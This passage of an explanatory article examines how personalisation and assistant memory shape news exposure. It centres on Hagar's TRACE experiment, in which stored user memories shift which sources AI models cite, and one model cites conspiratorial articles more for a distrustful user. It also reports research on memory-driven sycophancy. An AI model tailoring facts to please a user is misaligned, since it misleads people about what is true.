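| Douyin trial | personalisation on or off | use, cognitive ability and polarisation |

The trial by Guess and colleagues comes closest to testing how ranking affects knowledge, but its chronological feed didn't show everyone the same selection. The Spotify and German trials compared shared and personalised selections more cleanly, but they didn't include a knowledge quiz.

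A better trial could combine the two designs. A news site could rank the same articles by predicted clicks, using everyone's behaviour for half its readers and each reader's own profile for the other half. After a few weeks, researchers could ask all the readers about the same events.

Researchers would need to compare readers' answers with one another as well as average their scores. An average of five out of ten could mean that everyone knows the same five events, so any two readers have five in common. If a separate random half of readers knows each event, two readers have only 2.5 in common on average. Allcott and colleagues recorded answers to each question, so researchers could already make this calculation for people who left Facebook and people who stayed.

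A trial of how ranking affects news knowledge would have to be large. Leaving Facebook altogether changed news knowledge by about 0.1 standard deviations, and a change in ranking alone would probably have a smaller effect. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half that size. Clicks are much easier to collect because websites already record them, whereas thousands of readers would have to agree to take a quiz.

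## Tests of AI assistants that remember their user

The news sites and platforms in these trials chose among articles, videos and posts that other people had made, whereas an AI assistant writes its own answer. If it remembers the user, it can change which sources it draws on, which facts it picks from them and how much emphasis it gives each fact.

Suppose an assistant knows that Ruth cycles to work and Omar runs a shop. Both ask it whether the town's new cycle lane has been a success. The council's report found that injuries fell, cycling rose, parking spaces disappeared and deliveries now take longer. The assistant tells Ruth the first three findings and Omar the last three. Both answers are accurate and cite the same report, so an auditor who compared only their links would find no personalisation. Comparing the findings would show that only two of the four appear in both answers.

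Someone who doubts a list of links can scroll down to see what ranked lower, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show what the chatbot left out. Ruth could turn the memory off and ask again. But a language model often answers the same question differently anyway, so she couldn't learn from one comparison what the memory had changed. Researchers need many answers to the same question to separate the memory's effect from this ordinary variation, which is also why search auditors needed identical accounts.

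### One answer for a very large public

Google's AI Overviews put a single written answer above the search results, whether or not the user asked for one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that they were reaching more than 2.5 billion people a month in May.

How often an overview appears depends heavily on the query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American queries for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* in March and April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no history. Overviews appeared for 13.7 per cent of all queries and 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions, but much less often for politically sensitive topics. A few months later, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) got overviews for 97 per cent of their English queries in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. They used 500 queries that people had typed into Bing, most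 of them about general knowledge. By contrast, the rates that Xu and colleagues report suggest that only about 8 per cent of the trending queries were questions. Li and colleagues also searched from Milan while signed in to a Google account, so the type of query may not explain the whole gap.

Few people click through to the sources behind these answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Only about 1 per cent of visits to a Google results page with an AI overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to these pages, against 15 per cent for pages without an overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, against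 16 per cent for pages without one.

The 1 per cent figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited sources. They also had to retrieve the search pages again in April, by which time some overviews may have changed. The lower number of clicks on ordinary results could partly reflect the kind of question that triggers an overview, though the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query. A randomised field trial by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, gives firmer evidence that overviews cause the drop. In that trial, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent without making users more satisfied.

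If people rarely open the cited pages, they depend on the overview to report them correctly. Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with its cited pages. About 11 per cent lacked support. The pages contradicted 4.1 per cent, and the other 7 per cent did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. The credibility of a source had little to do with how faithfully the overview reported it.

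Nearly 30 per cent of the websites that Google's overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The cited sites were on average more credible than the ones on that page, so this isn't necessarily bad for readers. But it means that Google now makes one selection of sites for the overview and another for the list of results, and most people see the overview first.

### Answers drawn from a person's own records

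Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets an assistant read a user's other Google data, so that its answers depend on who is asking. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced it on 14 January for American users of Google's chatbot, the Gemini app. Google added it to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, on 22 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026).

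At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, and they had to choose to connect their Gmail and Google Photos. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* gives the example of a family planning a weekend away. AI Mode could find the hotel booking in their email and suggest an old-fashioned ice-cream parlour because their photos included many ice-cream selfies. Google warned in the same post that the system might connect unrelated topics or misunderstand context.

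The feature then spread quickly:

- In March Google extended it more widely in the United States, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Expands Personal Intelligence Across Gemini, Chrome in the US*.
- In May Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) promised it in AI Mode in nearly 200 countries and territories, without a subscription. TechCabal's *Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026* (2026) noticed that another Google page still described it that day as available only in the United States.
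- On 23 November Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, added Google Wallet, which holds information about a user's spending, with Google Drive and chats from the Gemini app to follow.

These dates show who may use the feature but not how many people do. According to Pichai, AI Mode had over a billion monthly users in May, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October that the Gemini app had also reached a billion. Neither total shows how many users have connected their email. That number could be far smaller, because the feature is off until someone turns it on.

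Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode will both take more account of a user's recent searches, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) described the change as coming soon. If it goes ahead, two people who type the same question may see different overviews, even if neither has connected services such as Wallet or Drive to Search.

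According to a Google help page, connecting an app gives all Search services permission to use the data, not just AI Mode. These services include Google News and Discover, a personalised feed of articles. The permission doesn't prove that they all use the data, but the same email could in principle affect both the answer to a question and the articles that a person sees without asking.

Google also plans an icon below tailored answers that shows which personal context AI Mode used. A user could then correct it, for example by typing that she is no longer a vegetarian. This would make a false profile easier to catch than in a feed. Unlike the "Try without" link for ordinary search results, the icon wouldn't show her the answer she would have got without the profile.

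### One stored sentence and 3,000 answers

Election questions are a better test than requests for an ice-cream parlour of whether an assistant's memory of its user interferes with the information it gives. The user's taste largely determines which parlour is the right answer, but it has no bearing on which party will win the Senate. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran a test with election questions in early October, a month before the American midterm elections.

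Hagar built a system called TRACE for running experiments on AI agents. It uses Pi, an open-source harness, which is a program that gives a language model its instructions, tools and memories. Companies usually keep much of this hidden, but with an open harness, a researcher can change one sentence of memory, keep everything else fixed and record exactly what the model received.

The experiment used five questions about the midterms, including whether fraud was likely to play a role and how voters could stay informed. For each question, Hagar assembled ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth made a false or unsupported claim, for example that fabricated postal ballots had changed a Senate result in Nevada. A model got these ten results whatever search terms it tried, and it could open a saved copy of each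 article.

The model received either no memory or one of nine short memories immediately before the question. Three of the memories each named a publisher that the user liked to read, with one publisher from each political group. Others gave the user's party, occupation or distrust of the media. One recorded only that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, which tested whether any memory at all would change the answers.

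Hagar tested three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Each model answered every question ten times under each of the ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 answers. Every answer with a memory had a counterpart without it, from the same model and with the same question and order of search results.

To measure political balance, Hagar took the first three articles cited in an answer, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number cited. An answer with one article from each group scores 0. Replacing the left-leaning article with a second right-leaning one raises the score to 0.67. The table gives average changes across the six models, and the asterisk marks a change that Hagar could not distinguish from zero.

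| Memory of the user | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | that publisher among the first three citations | +33.0 points |
| Likes a centrist publisher | that publisher among the first three citations | +32.7 points |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | that publisher among the first three citations | +39.0 points |
| Is a Republican | political balance | +0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | political balance | −0.035* |
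| Distrusts mainstream media | political balance | +0.123 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | false or conspiratorial article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |

Naming a publisher in the memory has a large and consistent effect. When the memory named a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna put that publisher among its first three citations in 58 per cent of answers, up from 8 per cent. The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so the memory mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. The OpenAI models cited only about three, so the memory often determined whether they cited the publisher at all.

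Party had a much smaller effect. A change of 0.125 means replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one answer out of five. The average gap between users the assistant remembered as Republicans and those it remembered as Democrats was about 0.16, or one such replacement in four answers. Two such users asking the same question would see a real difference, but most of their first three sources would still have the same politics.

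The Republican result is also hard to call a filter bubble. Without any memory, all six models leaned left in their first three citations, although the articles on offer were balanced. GPT-6.1 Sol leaned furthest, at −0.36, and responded most to the Republican memory, with a change of +0.24 that still left it at about −0.12. A user it remembered as Republican therefore got a more even selection than a user it had no memory of. Hagar did not test whether the left-leaning articles answered the questions better, so it is unclear whether the more even selection was also a better one.

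The occupation memories tested whether models would infer a user's politics from their job. American college professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups and estate agents among the most Republican, but neither memory had a significant effect. The models responded to what the memory stated, with no clear sign that they inferred a party from a job.

### How strong is the misinformation result?

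The 6.3-point rise in citations of false or conspiratorial articles is the most alarming number in the experiment and the least secure. Each model gave 50 answers with the distrust memory and 50 without it:

| Model | Cited the article, no memory | Cited the article, distrust memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| All three OpenAI models | 0% | 0% |

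Only the change for Opus was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The average rise across the other five models was 1.6 points. Across the three Claude models the average rise was 12.7 points, but when Hagar used a different statistical method, the estimate fell to 6.5 points and the margin of error included zero. Dropping either of two questions also left one of the main tests inconclusive.

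An assistant can also cite an article to criticise it. Hagar counted every reference to these articles, including those that criticised the claim, so an assistant that links to a rumour about postal ballots while telling a suspicious user why it is wrong would count the same as one that repeats it. Almost none of the references appeared among an answer's first three sources.

The memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was also developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms. A model might have cited an article alleging fraud because the user was evidently interested in the subject, and someone who distrusted the media for other reasons might have got a different answer. So there is good evidence that Opus cited such articles more often for this particular user, but not that distrust of the media generally leads assistants to spread misinformation.

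The houseplant memory also moved Opus's political balance 0.13 to the right, more than the Republican memory did and not much less than the 0.17 for media distrust. It had no detectable effect on the average of the six models, and with so many comparisons, the Opus result could easily be chance. Still, it is a reason to rely more on the averages than on any single model's score.

### From an open test setup to a commercial product

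Hagar notes that TRACE doesn't reproduce any company's product and that its results may not carry over. They could be too high or too low. TRACE always gave the model one relevant sentence directly before the question, whereas a commercial assistant may hold hundreds of facts about a person and must select those that seem relevant. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a system that retrieves specific details and reasons across several sources. If such a system doesn't retrieve a user's favourite newspaper when she asks about the Senate, that preference can't affect the answer.

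On the other hand, a real assistant writes its own search terms. If it remembers that Omar likes Fox News, it might search for Fox News's coverage and find articles that nobody else's assistant does. TRACE prevented this by returning the same ten articles for any search. A long history might also reveal someone's politics more clearly than the word "professor" does.

The experiment measured which articles the models cited, not what they told the user, and a study by Li and colleagues suggests that a change in citations is a poor guide to a change in content. Li and colleagues compared AI overviews for the same questions on Google in English, Google in Chinese and the Chinese search engine Baidu. Google's English and Chinese overviews had only 179 websites in common out of 5,341. Yet on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the median similarity of matched answers was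 between 0.70 and 0.81 across the three comparisons. The study compared the websites for all questions together rather than question by question, so it doesn't prove that any two similar answers used different sources.

Readers of AI Overviews rarely open the sources. If readers of chatbot answers behave the same way, citing a different newspaper will affect what they know only if the wording of the answer changes too. TRACE saves every answer in full, so researchers could split the answers into separate claims, as Xu and colleagues did, and count how many change with the assistant's memory of the user.

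### Agreement and accuracy

Other researchers have studied the assistants' answers. Hagar cites Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that both explicit prompts and stored memories can increase sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) found that the identity a user states can shift a chatbot's recommendations. In an audit during the 2024 American election, Cen and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers varied with demographic details in the prompt.

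The last two of these studies put the user's details in the prompt. For the model, this may be almost the same as remembering them, since in TRACE the memory also reached it as a line of text before the question. The difference is greater for the user, who knows what she has just typed but may have forgotten what she told the assistant earlier. According to Hagar, people often don't edit these memories themselves and don't realise how much the systems store.

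A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who ask how a pension reform affects them should get different answers, so researchers testing whether memory makes answers less accurate need questions with one right answer for everybody. Even then, an average score could hide the problem. Suppose an assistant would normally get 100 such questions right, but its user holds false beliefs about ten of them. If the assistant agrees with her on five of those, its score falls only to 95 per cent, even though it wrongly answered half the questions on which she needed correcting.

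Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves. The result doesn't show whether an assistant's memory affects what people learn. A direct test would randomly turn memory on or off for people who have used an assistant for months, then give them all the same quiz.

### More like a feed than a search engine?

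Hagar concludes that AI agents are closer to personalised social media than to traditional search engines. They do at first seem very different from web search, since audits of search engines found little personalisation beyond location, while a single sentence of memory changed what all six models cited.

But the two kinds of test gave the systems very different information. Hannák and colleagues had accounts click on Fox News for a month and checked whether Google's results changed, whereas Hagar told the models which publisher the user liked. Hagar's test might be more comparable to adding "Fox News" to a search, which would change the results on any search engine. The occupation memories were closer to the indirect clues that a profile usually contains, and they had no clear effect. TRACE is therefore strong evidence that assistants act on stated preferences, but not that they infer preferences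 from indirect clues, as a feed does.

Like a search engine, an assistant starts from a question. The experiment didn't reward the models for keeping the user's attention. A company could train an assistant to do that, but an assistant can remember its user without such training.

An assistant that remembers its user is much more like a feed when outsiders try to audit it. Auditors could learn a lot about Google Search from new accounts because most people got nearly the same results. They can learn much less from a new account when an assistant's answers depend on years of someone's email and conversations. Researchers who study TikTok already face this difficulty.

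Feeds also learn from how users react to the items they show, and an assistant with memory could do the same. It might cite the *Washington Examiner* because Omar once praised it. If he then asks about the article, the system could record a stronger interest in the paper and cite it more often. This feedback loop couldn't form in the TRACE trials, because each one started a new conversation with a memory that the model couldn't alter. Hagar proposes testing longer and contradictory memories, and letting the agents search the live web.
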